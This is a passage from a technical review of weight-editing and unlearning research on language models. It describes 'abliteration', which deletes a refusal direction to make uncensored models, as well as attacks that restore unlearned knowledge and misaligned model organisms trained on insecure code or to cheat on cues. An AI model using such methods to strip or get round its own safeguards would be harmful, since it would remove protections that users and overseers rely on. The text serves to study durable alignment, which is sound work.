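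The preference-trained OLMo-2-7B model barely responded, with an average change of 0.03 nats, although its tokenizer handles all the targets. Preference training had spread its changes to the unembedding widely in OLMo, but the spread was even larger in a Tulu model whose target words fell by 1.9 nats, so the failure remains unexplained. A recipe that covers every writer and uses a direction tied to the output works in most models, but it can still have almost no effect in another.

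### What an inert edit rules out

When an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, measuring the readout again helps to show why. If r is still 1.8 or 1.9 out of 2.0, the edit barely changed what the probe measures, so the result is not evidence for or against the model relying on it. If r is zero at every layer and token position and the behaviour persists, the model can produce the behaviour without u, though it may still depend on other directions that the same matrices write to.

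Nadaf's three edits all used the identity lift and left the disposition in place. They deleted at most 12 of the 5,120 directions in which a writer can change the stream. Nadaf therefore limits the conclusion to the identity-lift basis, since nobody has deleted the write core after training or built the pullback. The result also depends on how many writers an edit changes, and two of the three edits changed only 6 of the 96.

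An edit that has no effect on a learned disposition doesn't show that weight editing can't remove it, because subtracting all of ΔW, the weight change from fine-tuning, always removes what fine-tuning added. It remains uncertain how much of ΔW an editor has to subtract, and along which directions, to remove the disposition while keeping the rest of what the model learned.

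## Weight edits that do change behaviour

Some weight edits change behaviour a great deal, even when they use the identity lift. The best-known example targets refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues devised the projection edit to delete a refusal direction. The edit, known as "abliteration", is now the standard way to make "uncensored" versions of open models.

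### Deleting the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Each layer supplies a candidate, and Glass and colleagues chose among them by their effect on the model's output, not by how well they separated the two sets of prompts. For three Llama models, they required that adding the direction make refusal more likely than compliance on harmless prompts. They discarded candidates that changed predictions on harmless prompts too much, then chose the remaining one whose deletion reduced refusal most.

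They then deleted the direction from the matrices that write to the residual stream in every layer. Two of Nadaf's three persona edits, which left misalignment in place, covered far fewer of these matrices. Coverage may not fully explain the different results, since the behaviours and the methods for choosing a direction also differed.

Glass and colleagues used a weaker edit on Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. It reduced the component along the refusal direction by an amount that varied by layer, and could leave some of it in place. An automated search chose the amounts, balancing fewer refusals against smaller changes on harmless prompts.

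They measured what share of 100 harmful requests each model refused, using another language model as the judge. They then trained the edited models further in one of two ways.

| Model | Edit | Unedited | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Full | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | Full | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
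| Qwen3-14B | Partial | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Partial | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The researchers estimate that 0.1% of the answers are refusals, which would be about 260. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model writes its own answers and training favours those that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model gave low scores to harmful answers, so this training also favoured refusal.

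Refusal largely returned after supervised fine-tuning but hardly at all after RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times higher, so this doesn't show that edits generally survive RLHF better. RLHF can also reward a refusal only if the model writes one, and the edited models wrote few.

### Refusal returned but the edit remained

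If fine-tuning had reversed the edit, the matrices would again write strongly along the refusal direction d. Glass and colleagues tested this with a vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖)

The subscripts stand for the fine-tuned, edited and original weights, and the length ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a matrix can write along d. The ratio is 0 if fine-tuning has restored none of the strength the edit removed and 1 if it has restored all of it.

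The mean ρ was 0.004 over 20 runs, which also included an edit that made answers shorter. For refusal after supervised fine-tuning, ρ was 0.010, although the edit had lost 69% of its effect on behaviour. Across all runs, ρ did not correlate significantly with the return of the behaviour (0.23).

The researchers give two figures for the largest recovery, 0.79% and 1.86%, which come from different measures. The higher figure is the largest ρ. The lower one is the largest share of the edit that fine-tuning cancelled:

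rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here E is the weight change made by the edit, U is the change made by the later fine-tuning, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a full projection of a single matrix, the two measures are related by

rev = ρ cos θ

where θ is the angle between dᵀU and dᵀW_orig. The vector dᵀW_orig records how much each input to the original matrix contributed to its output along d. So ρ counts any new writing along d, while rev counts only writing that follows the old pattern. The mean cosine was 0.071 over the six runs with a full projection of the refusal direction. With that cosine, a ρ of 0.02 would mean that fine-tuning had reversed only 0.14% of the edit.

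Two random vectors with thousands of entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or less, so fine-tuning tended slightly to restore the old pattern. It also changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. Both effects are far too small to count as undoing the edit.

However, the refusal direction may still matter when ρ is small, because the matrix's output along d also depends on how well its input z matches the pattern. Suppose that on harmful prompts z has a cosine of 0.05 with the old pattern and 0.5 with the new one. Even if the new pattern is only 2% as long, it produces 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 20% of the old output along d. Measuring the activations on harmful prompts after fine-tuning, or deleting d a second time, would show whether this happened. Glass and colleagues did neither, and they measured only the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices,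 so they don't know which part of the model brought refusal back.

### Another route or a new lesson

Refusal may have returned because the edit only blocked the usual route from a harmful request to a refusal, and fine-tuning opened another route to a disposition that was still there. Or the edit may have removed the disposition, and the model relearned it from the 260 or so refusals in the training data.

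The small number of refusals favours the first explanation, since a model that learns to refuse from so few examples probably already has most of what refusing requires. But any competent chat model might learn to refuse from a few hundred demonstrations, even if it had never refused before.

The results for the other edit weakly favour the second explanation. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brevity, which cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, which has few examples that directly oppose brevity, the average was still only 68.6. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, but SOLAR lost all of it, so fine-tuning can undo an edit even when little in the training data clearly opposes it.

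As a control, the researchers ran the same fine-tuning on the unedited models, where the mean refusal rate rose from 0.90 to 0.94. They conclude that fine-tuning the edited models reversed the edit's effect. But the control can't rule out that the fine-tuning taught those models to refuse again, because four of the unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests and had almost no room to increase. SOLAR had more room, and its rate rose from 0.60 to 0.79, so the data probably did teach it to refuse more.

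A better control would be to fine-tune the edited models on the same data with every refusal filtered out. If refusal still returned, the disposition must have survived the edit, because nothing in the data would have taught it. If it didn't, the refusals in the data caused the earlier return, either by reviving the old disposition or by creating a new one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train a chat model that had never learned to refuse on the unfiltered data and compare how quickly it and the edited models began refusing. Glass and colleagues ran neither test, though they suggest varying the share of refusals in the data.

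The two models with partial edits kept the least of the effect, 15% for Qwen and none for SOLAR, compared with 38 to 56% for the Llama models. This would be expected if fine-tuning could build on a leftover component of the refusal direction. But there are only two such models, both from other families, so other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

### Side effects on unrelated decisions

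Deleting the refusal direction can affect decisions that have nothing to do with refusal. In one experiment, edited and unedited versions of two models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, predicted weekly whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. They made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks, all with identical prompts and software. None of the models refused the task, so any difference in the predictions was a side effect of the edit.

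The edited models were more optimistic, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, confirming a preregistered prediction. They also wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when told to criticise their own answers, though these two results are exploratory. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. A decline in the models' ability to follow instructions did not explain the differences.

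The edited models were compared only with unedited ones, so the optimism may not be specific to the refusal direction. Deleting a random direction of the same kind might also have shifted the predictions. Either way, tests on harmful requests alone would not have revealed the change.

### Directions taken from fine-tuning

Contrastive weight steering takes its direction from the weights themselves. Its developers start with one model and fine-tune it in two opposite ways. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, they first have the model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for sycophancy. They then collect answers under a prompt that asks for the opposite. They remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, which gives the weights θ₊ and θ₋. The steering vector is

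w = θ₊ − θ₋

The edit adds or subtracts a multiple of w, as in task arithmetic. It can use every direction in which the two copies differ, in every matrix that the fine-tuning changed.

The developers compared weight steering with activation steering along a persona direction. On sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answers and not just their tone. They also trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again reduced the resulting sycophancy more than activation steering did.

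The results for misalignment were similar. Activation steering towards "evil" carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning and final answer also disagreed more often under activation steering. A third test used a model trained never to refuse school mathematics questions. Weight steering made it refuse harmful requests phrased as such questions, but activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusals into the original training also worked surprisingly well.

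These comparisons used one main form of activation steering and fairly simple tasks, and the checks for side effects used multiple-choice tests. The results show that weight directions can change behaviour in ways that carry over to new kinds of question, but they don't show that subtracting w removes a disposition.

Subtracting a multiple of w could stop the misaligned answers but leave in place other changes that make misalignment easy to relearn. If τ is the update that made a model misaligned and c is its cosine with w, subtracting the best-fitting multiple of w removes a share c² of τ's squared length. When c is 0.3, for example, 91% remains. The developers found that this cosine distinguished most updates that caused emergent misalignment from harmless ones, so w does have something in common with the updates that caused it. A larger multiple might stop the answers more reliably, but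 by adding an opposite tendency.

### Training against a readout

Another approach holds an activation direction fixed and trains the weights until the model's activations no longer point along it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) call their version PACE in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. It is meant to stop the model from adopting a persona, such as a sycophantic or evil one, even when someone requests it in the system prompt. This goal goes further than restoring the model's old default.

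They first collect pairs of answers to the same question, one in the unwanted persona and one in a desirable counterpart, such as honest and supportive. The difference between the average activations gives the persona direction v, scaled to length one. For each question, let h be the model's activation at the end of a prompt that asks for the persona, and h_c the original model's activation when the prompt asks for the counterpart. The training loss, averaged over questions, is

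ReLU(⟨v, h⟩ − ⟨v, h_c⟩ + m) + λ(1 − cos(h⊥, h_c⊥))

The first term lowers the persona reading until it is at least m below the counterpart's. The second term, weighted by λ, turns the rest of the activation, h⊥, towards the corresponding part of the counterpart's activation.

Li and colleagues tested each term separately. Gemma-4-12B scored 0.2 for sycophancy before training, on a scale where 0 means full expression of the persona and 100 means none. Training with the first term alone raised the score to 18.3, with the second alone to 14.9, and with both to 59.2. The fixed direction was therefore much less effective without a target for the rest of the activation.

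The researchers chose a layer by considering both how well v separated the two kinds of prompt and the effect of steering, because separation alone would have been misleading. For hallucination in Gemma, v separated the prompts perfectly at layer 42, yet steering against it there lowered the persona's expression by only 1.5 points out of 100.

In the main experiments, they updated all the weights of three models in 75 steps, using 400 pairs of answers. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B are below. For the last column, another language model tried five times per question to bring the persona out by writing new text around the question, and the column gives the worst result of the five. It covers 50 questions, while the other columns cover 250 prompts.

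| Persona | Original | After PACE | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100 | 91.5 |

The effect also lasted through five-turn conversations, and the suppression of the impolite persona also held in four other languages. However, the edits lowered Llama's average score on four general benchmarks from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 66.1.

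Li and colleagues also had to measure the quality of the answers, as their short trial of impoliteness showed. Two of the older unlearning methods scored 73.7 and 75.0, but their output had broken down so badly that the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of 250 answers. PACE raised the quality score in the same setting from 74 to 93, although it lowered the quality of Llama's answers for the hallucinating persona.

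PACE's design suggests that it leaves part of each persona in place. Its loss depends on activations at one layer, such as layer 16 of Llama's 32 for sycophancy. The layers above receive no gradient, so the loss doesn't change how they turn a persona's activations into words. If a prompt or later training produced the old activations again, those layers would probably respond as before. The partial return of sycophancy and hallucination under attack is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it.

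### Deleted rows and an added signal

Even small edits can change behaviour, but deleting weights doesn't necessarily remove a disposition. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) zeroed rows of Qwen3-14B's weight matrices to change how often it refuses. To choose the rows, they trained a copy of the model, the Reader, to describe what a model had learned from a weight update. Even with 100 attempts per update, the Reader correctly described a new behaviour for only 16% of updates and a new fact for only 2%.

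Their editing method, MetaEdit, doesn't need the Reader to write a description. The researchers supply a sentence, such as one reporting that an update taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and compute the gradient g of the Reader's loss on that sentence. They shortlist the 50,000 rows most specific to the sentence and calculate for each

D = ⟨row of the original model, matching row of g⟩

They then zeroed the rows with the most negative D. At the largest setting, this zeroed 10,445 rows, or 0.5% of the total. On 1,253 harmful prompts, the refusal rate rose from 57.9% to 64.1% with the sentence about refusing and fell to 55.4% with one about complying.

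Chen and colleagues report that most of their baselines, which used random rows, three established pruning methods and gradients from the original model, gave no such separation. The control using the original model's gradients is the most informative, because it suggests that training the Reader helped. However, the fall of 2.5 points is small, and the researchers counted refusals by matching fixed phrases. They also didn't report how often the edited models gave garbled answers to harmless prompts.

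The rule for choosing rows is also puzzling, because zeroing a row changes the loss by about −D, so deleting rows with a negative D should make the target sentence less likely. But the refusal rate moved in the intended direction, which suggests that the first-order argument doesn't explain why the edit works. After the edit meant to reduce refusals, the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts, so the edit removed at most a small part of the disposition.

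MetaEdit can also shift selected rows a small step against the gradient instead of zeroing them. When the edit used a sentence about planning and checking, expressions of backtracking in mathematical answers rose from 0.33 to 0.69 per 1,000 tokens. An edit of the same size using a less specific sentence raised the rate to 0.51, and putting the description in the prompt raised it to 0.35. Accuracy hardly changed. This edit adds a tendency rather than removing one.

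The smallest edit addressed the opposite problem, too much doubt. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that often failed at mathematics because it kept reconsidering its answer. In the first test, 111 of 128 attempts reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra could inspect the weights and run the model 50 times, but it couldn't use gradients or train the model.

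It changed one column of the MLP down-projection in layer 23, close to the output. If the MLP's internal activations are a, column 507 holds what the layer writes when unit 507 is active. The edit subtracts a vector u from that column, so the layer's output changes from Wa to

Wa − a₅₀₇u

The vector u points from the output directions of words like "Therefore" and "So" towards those of words like "Wait" and "Maybe". The edit makes words of doubt less likely whenever unit 507 is positive.

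The edit changed 1,023 stored numbers. On 128 questions reserved for checking it, correct answers rose from 9 to 52. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems Astra had not seen, accuracy rose from 8.35% to 37.80%.

Hu and colleagues report controls on 48 questions with a shorter token limit:

| Change to column 507 | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract u | 20 |
| Subtract a random vector of the same length | 10 |
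| Set the column to zero | 4 |
| Add half of u | 0 |

The direction clearly matters, though one random vector is a weak comparison. At the full token limit, subtracting exactly u had the largest effect, with 28 of 48 correct, compared with 18 when the edit subtracted 2u.

Setting the column to zero is the most useful control for deciding whether the edit removed anything. It didn't help, so the improvement can't come from deleting unit 507's original output. The edit adds a new signal that opposes words of doubt and leaves in place everything in earlier layers that led the model to doubt itself. This is close to the fixed penalty in Yang and Yeung's penalised model.

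Two further searches by Astra found different edits to the same matrix. One changed about two million numbers and raised accuracy by 27.3 percentage points, and the other changed about one million and raised it by 5.0. So, as with edited facts, a successful edit doesn't show where a disposition is located. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 97.7% of the problems, Astra found no edit worth keeping for mathematics.

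### What the working edits have in common

Most of these edits use directions or locations that researchers had already tested for their effect on the model's output. Glass and colleagues selected a refusal direction by adding and deleting it, Li and colleagues steered the model before choosing a layer, and Astra tried several strengths of its column edit. Contrastive weight steering doesn't need such a test to find its direction, which comes from weight changes that had already produced the behaviour.

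Counteracting a disposition is easier than removing it. An editor can add an opposing signal in a single column of a weight matrix, but deleting a direction requires editing many of the model's weights.

The tests of durability were much less thorough than the tests of immediate effect. Li and colleagues used adversarial prompts, longer conversations and translations, which is good evidence that PACE doesn't depend on particular wordings. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues retrained their edited models. Glass and colleagues retrained theirs on ordinary data, and the refusal edit lost more than two thirds of its effect. But even they couldn't tell how much of the disposition the edit had removed, because they had no reference model that had never learned to refuse.

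## Testing an edit by trying to bring the behaviour back

A recovery test checks whether an edited model can be made to show the old behaviour again. If the behaviour returns, either the edit didn't fully remove the disposition or the test itself supplied the behaviour. For example, refusal returned after Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models, but the fine-tuning data contained some refusals, so either explanation is possible.

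Experimenters have tried to bring the behaviour back by retraining on the original kind of data, retraining on unrelated data, changing the prompt, and changing the activations while the model runs. These methods can produce the behaviour in different ways, so each needs its own control.

### Facts that don't reveal one another

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test in which retraining can't teach the model the answers it is tested on. They divided a set of unwanted facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, into five parts of 157 questions each. After a model (usually Llama 3 8B) had unlearned all five parts, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth.

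The design depends on the facts being independent. Knowing the year of one treaty doesn't help date an unrelated earthquake, so a model that had lost the fifth part couldn't relearn it from the other four. But if unlearning had only taught the model to avoid giving correct dates, retraining on some dates could undo that habit, and the model could then give the rest too.

They measured the result on the held-out facts as

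recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise any model's score.

The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means 70.4% correct, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge still came back.

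To check that the test answers couldn't be inferred from the training questions, Deeb and Roger used random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after training on the others. They also built a model that was certain to contain the answers, by training the birthdays into the lower half of its layers and applying unlearning only to the upper half. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden facts.

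When a model had instead learned the birthdays in ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. That is roughly what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, an edit may work better on a model organism, which acquired its disposition in fine-tuning, than on a tendency learned in pretraining.

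A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others.

### Why a disposition can't be divided in the same way

Suppose an experimenter retrains an edited model on bad medical advice and tests it on questions about politics. The retraining can make the model's political answers worse, although the medical advice contains nothing about politics. The medical model organisms show that this can happen even to a chat model that has never been misaligned. The answers depend on a shared tendency even when the prompts are separate, so training on some answers changes the others.

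The control therefore has to be a second model that never had the disposition and receives the same retraining. The ratio introduced earlier compares how much retraining each model needs to show the behaviour.

### Relearning from insecure code

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a retraining test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made 29.5% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned. They tried several ways to suppress the behaviour, most of which used 500 questions about safety and everyday problems, and then trained each resulting model on the insecure code again.

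Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on good answers to the 500 questions. Gradient ascent trained it to make the insecure code less likely. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled several answers to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that starts some answers with the opening words of a misaligned answer from the model organism. The reward depends only on what the model writes after those words, so the model learns to turn a bad answer into a good one partway through.

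The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs. Both reinforcement-learning models also had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first.

| Model before retraining | No retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
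| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

He and colleagues describe suppression by supervised fine-tuning as fragile because misalignment rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. But the first row shows that the original model reached 13.3% after 2,000 examples, while the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning was still at 11.4% after 12,000. The suppressed model therefore needed about six times as many examples, or more, to reach the same rate. Since a model that never had the disposition gets worse faster, the rise isn't evidence that the disposition survived.

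The early part of the curve is less clear. Three other judge models also rated the original model as more misaligned from 2,000 examples onwards, but at 500 examples one of them rated 13.9% of the suppressed model's answers as misaligned, compared with 5.6% of the original's. Those figures may come from single runs. More measurements would be most useful in the first few hundred examples, because a disposition that survived the edit would be most likely to show there.

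Difficulty in bringing the behaviour back doesn't show removal here, because the safety training taught the suppressed model something the original model had never learned. A fairer control would give the original model the same 500 safety examples before training it on the insecure code. If it then resisted misalignment better than the suppressed model, the suppressed model would still have something left of its earlier training. He and colleagues don't report this comparison.

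PEARL's low figures are good evidence that its effect lasts. Misalignment also stayed at or below 2% on 48 other questions not used in training. Part of the advantage could come from PEARL sampling more answers, but GRPO with the same number still reached 1.5% after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. However, recovering from a bad opening is an additional learned skill, which the model could have whether or not the old disposition remained.

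Retraining can also repair damage that an edit caused. In another version of gradient ascent, the researchers made the organism's own misaligned answers less likely. Right afterwards, 32.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, but the rate fell to 12.7% after training on 2,000 examples of insecure code. In a similar case, the researchers found that gradient ascent had made the answers incoherent and further training restored normal ability. A recovery curve for a damaged model therefore combines any return of the behaviour with the repair of the damage.

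### More resistant than a model that never learned

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a larger gap of the same kind in *DETER*, which studies medical knowledge instead of a disposition. They trained small language models from scratch on web text after removing the most medical documents, which made up as much as 20% of the text. For some models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They call this suppression during pretraining.

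They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on the unfiltered text at predicting such papers. At 1,030 million parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model 2.09 million, or 20.36 times as many before rounding. At 113 million parameters, the ratio was 3.05. At the largest size, a model edited with RMU, which changes the activations of an already trained model, needed 1.47 times as many tokens as the filtered model.

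This protection is small in absolute terms, since every model reached the target and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Each model also had only one pretraining run. But if suppression just left a model ignorant, the suppressed model should learn medicine about as easily as the filtered one, which saw little of it. A ratio of 20 is hard to reconcile with that, so the suppressed model must have acquired something that makes medicine harder to learn.

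The suppressed model may have needed more fine-tuning because it started out worse at medicine. Its loss on medical test questions was 4.09 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. But RMU raised the loss even more, by 4.69, and was easy to undo. In another comparison, two suppressed models had losses on PubMed text that were 0.47 and 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, yet they needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as filtering. How badly a model performs after suppression is therefore a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

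The suppressed model's loss fell gradually during fine-tuning and stayed above the filtered model's throughout. If the knowledge were intact behind a block, the loss would probably have fallen steeply once fine-tuning broke the block, as it did for RMU. The result suggests that suppression changed the features a model would use to learn medicine. The suppressed model's loss on biology questions was also somewhat higher than the filtered model's, which fits this explanation because biology shares many of those features. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organise it.

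In either case, the medical documents still affect the suppressed model. Gradient ascent pushed it away from their wording, so different documents would have produced different weights. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal requires that the weights contain no information about the forgotten material. By that definition, if the suppressed model is more resistant than an ignorant model, there is reason to doubt that removal was complete.

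This makes the recovery ratio harder to interpret. A leftover disposition lowers the ratio and added resistance raises it, so the two could cancel to give a ratio of about 1. After supervised fine-tuning, He and colleagues' model may have had both. Before retraining, it was more misaligned than the original model (3.8% compared with 1.5%), but it got worse more slowly during retraining. A ratio near 1 is better evidence of removal when the edit, such as subtracting an update, had no obvious way to make the model resist the later training.

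### Training on unrelated data

Training on data that doesn't contain the behaviour avoids much of this difficulty, because if the behaviour returns, the model can't have copied it from the data. He and colleagues trained their suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions in mathematics and programming, and misalignment didn't return. It fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning and stayed below 1% in the reinforcement-learning models.

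A second model organism, which had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, behaved differently. One such cue was a claim that a senior researcher had chosen that answer. The researchers took questions the model answered correctly without the cue and counted how often adding the cue changed its answer to the wrong one.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating rate | After unrelated training |
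|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | not reported |
| Organism | 70.3% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |

After the unrelated training, the cheating rate roughly doubled in all three suppressed models, although the training data had no such cues. The original model already followed 26.1% of the cues, and suppression had made the models follow fewer cues than that. The unrelated training may therefore have moved them back towards the original model's behaviour, rather than revived the organism's disposition. A rate above what the original model shows after the same training would be much better evidence that the disposition had survived.

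Retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating raised the cheating rate to 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.3% after GRPO and 21.8% after PEARL. Without the original model's rate after the same retraining, these figures don't show whether the models recovered the cheating or learned it again.

If a model stays well behaved after unrelated training, that is only weak evidence that the edit removed the disposition, because the training may not have affected whatever holds the behaviour back. Unrelated data is also harder to find than it seems. For example, Glass and colleagues' general instruction data contained refusals.

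### Data with the same form

How fast a behaviour returns depends on the form of the retraining data as well as its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* with TOFU, the benchmark of invented facts described earlier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget ten fictional authors, then asked the model for their full names, with questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date.

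The researchers retrained the model on one of two datasets. One contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for full names, in the same form as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of the forgotten names, even after many steps, while retraining on the names of other authors restored them after only a few.

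This is surprising because questions about the forgotten authors can contain their names. In Yoon and colleagues' example, the question asks for the city and country where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and his full name is the answer to the test question. The other dataset doesn't contain the forgotten names, so the model couldn't have learned them from it. The names must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had apparently suppressed answers to questions of that form.

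An experimenter who used only the first dataset might have concluded that the names were gone. Quick recovery from same-form data shows that something remains, but not how much, because the speed also depends on how closely the retraining data match the questions used in unlearning. To compare two edits fairly, an experimenter would need retraining data that match the questions used in each edit equally well.

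Yoon and colleagues measured how similar sentences were in form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another. On a scale where 1 means identical, the same-form data scored 0.45 and the other questions scored 0.23. This is a rough measure of syntax, because both shared words and shared structure raise the score.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that training on data about the same subject restored forgotten text best. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets gave the model more updates. When they used the same number of steps for each dataset and took the best result, most of the advantage of same-subject data disappeared. On a set of questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the character.

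That result should be treated with some caution. The score measured how many words an answer shared, in order, with the original model's answer, so a damaged model might score higher just by writing ordinary sentences again. Counting exact names, as in the test with authors, avoids this problem.

The same effect could mislead a test for a disposition. Suppose an edit taught a model to be careful when asked for short advice. Retraining on short bad advice might undo that habit quickly, while retraining on insecure code might take much longer, even if both acted on the same underlying tendency. Retraining a reference model on each dataset would show how much of the difference comes from the data alone.

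### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt does not change the weights, so any disposition it reveals was already in the model. But the model could also show the behaviour only because the user asked for it, for example by requesting a villain's lines. The control is to give the same prompt to a model without the disposition.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%. Both models gave misaligned answers far more often when a system prompt asked only that they write the answer as a Python string.

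| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The mixtures ranged from 0% to 100% insecure code, so the series includes the control this test needs. The format alone can't explain why the overall rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code.

The cue can also be a topic, such as fish. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to users who wanted to make a quick buck or were bored on a road trip. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, but the misaligned answers weren't about recipes, so the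 models had learned more than to poison fish dishes.

These models show how a disposition can depend on a narrow cue from the start. The good examples were part of the same training, so nobody had edited the models to remove a disposition. The result described earlier is a closer parallel to an edit, because the 10,000 helpful conversations came after the training on insecure code, and the Python format could still bring out misalignment.

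If the behaviour returns under a new prompt, that is strong evidence that the edit didn't remove the disposition under every condition. If it doesn't return, we still learn little about prompts that nobody tried. Experimenters found these cues because they knew what the training data looked like, so a developer who doesn't know where a tendency came from has a much harder search. Averaging across questions can also hide cues, because on some questions a larger share of insecure code produced fewer misaligned answers.

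### Changing the activations

An experimenter can also shift an edited model's activations while it runs. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, using TOFU, a set of facts about 200 fictional authors, in the original English and in translations into four other languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the facts, then trained the models to say "I don't know" about two of the authors. When both stages were in English, Qwen's score on the facts about those two fell from 93 to about 3.

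To find a direction that might reverse the edit, they went back to the fine-tuned model and made it unlearn some different authors. At each layer they compared the activations of the two models on English questions about those authors. The average difference, scaled to length one, gives a vector g that describes what unlearning does to the activations in general. They then subtracted it in the model that had forgotten the first two authors:

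h ← h − α‖h‖g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and α, which was 0.5 or 0.8, sets the strength. Applying the change at three neighbouring layers recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The English vector also recovered some of the answers in other languages, particularly Chinese.

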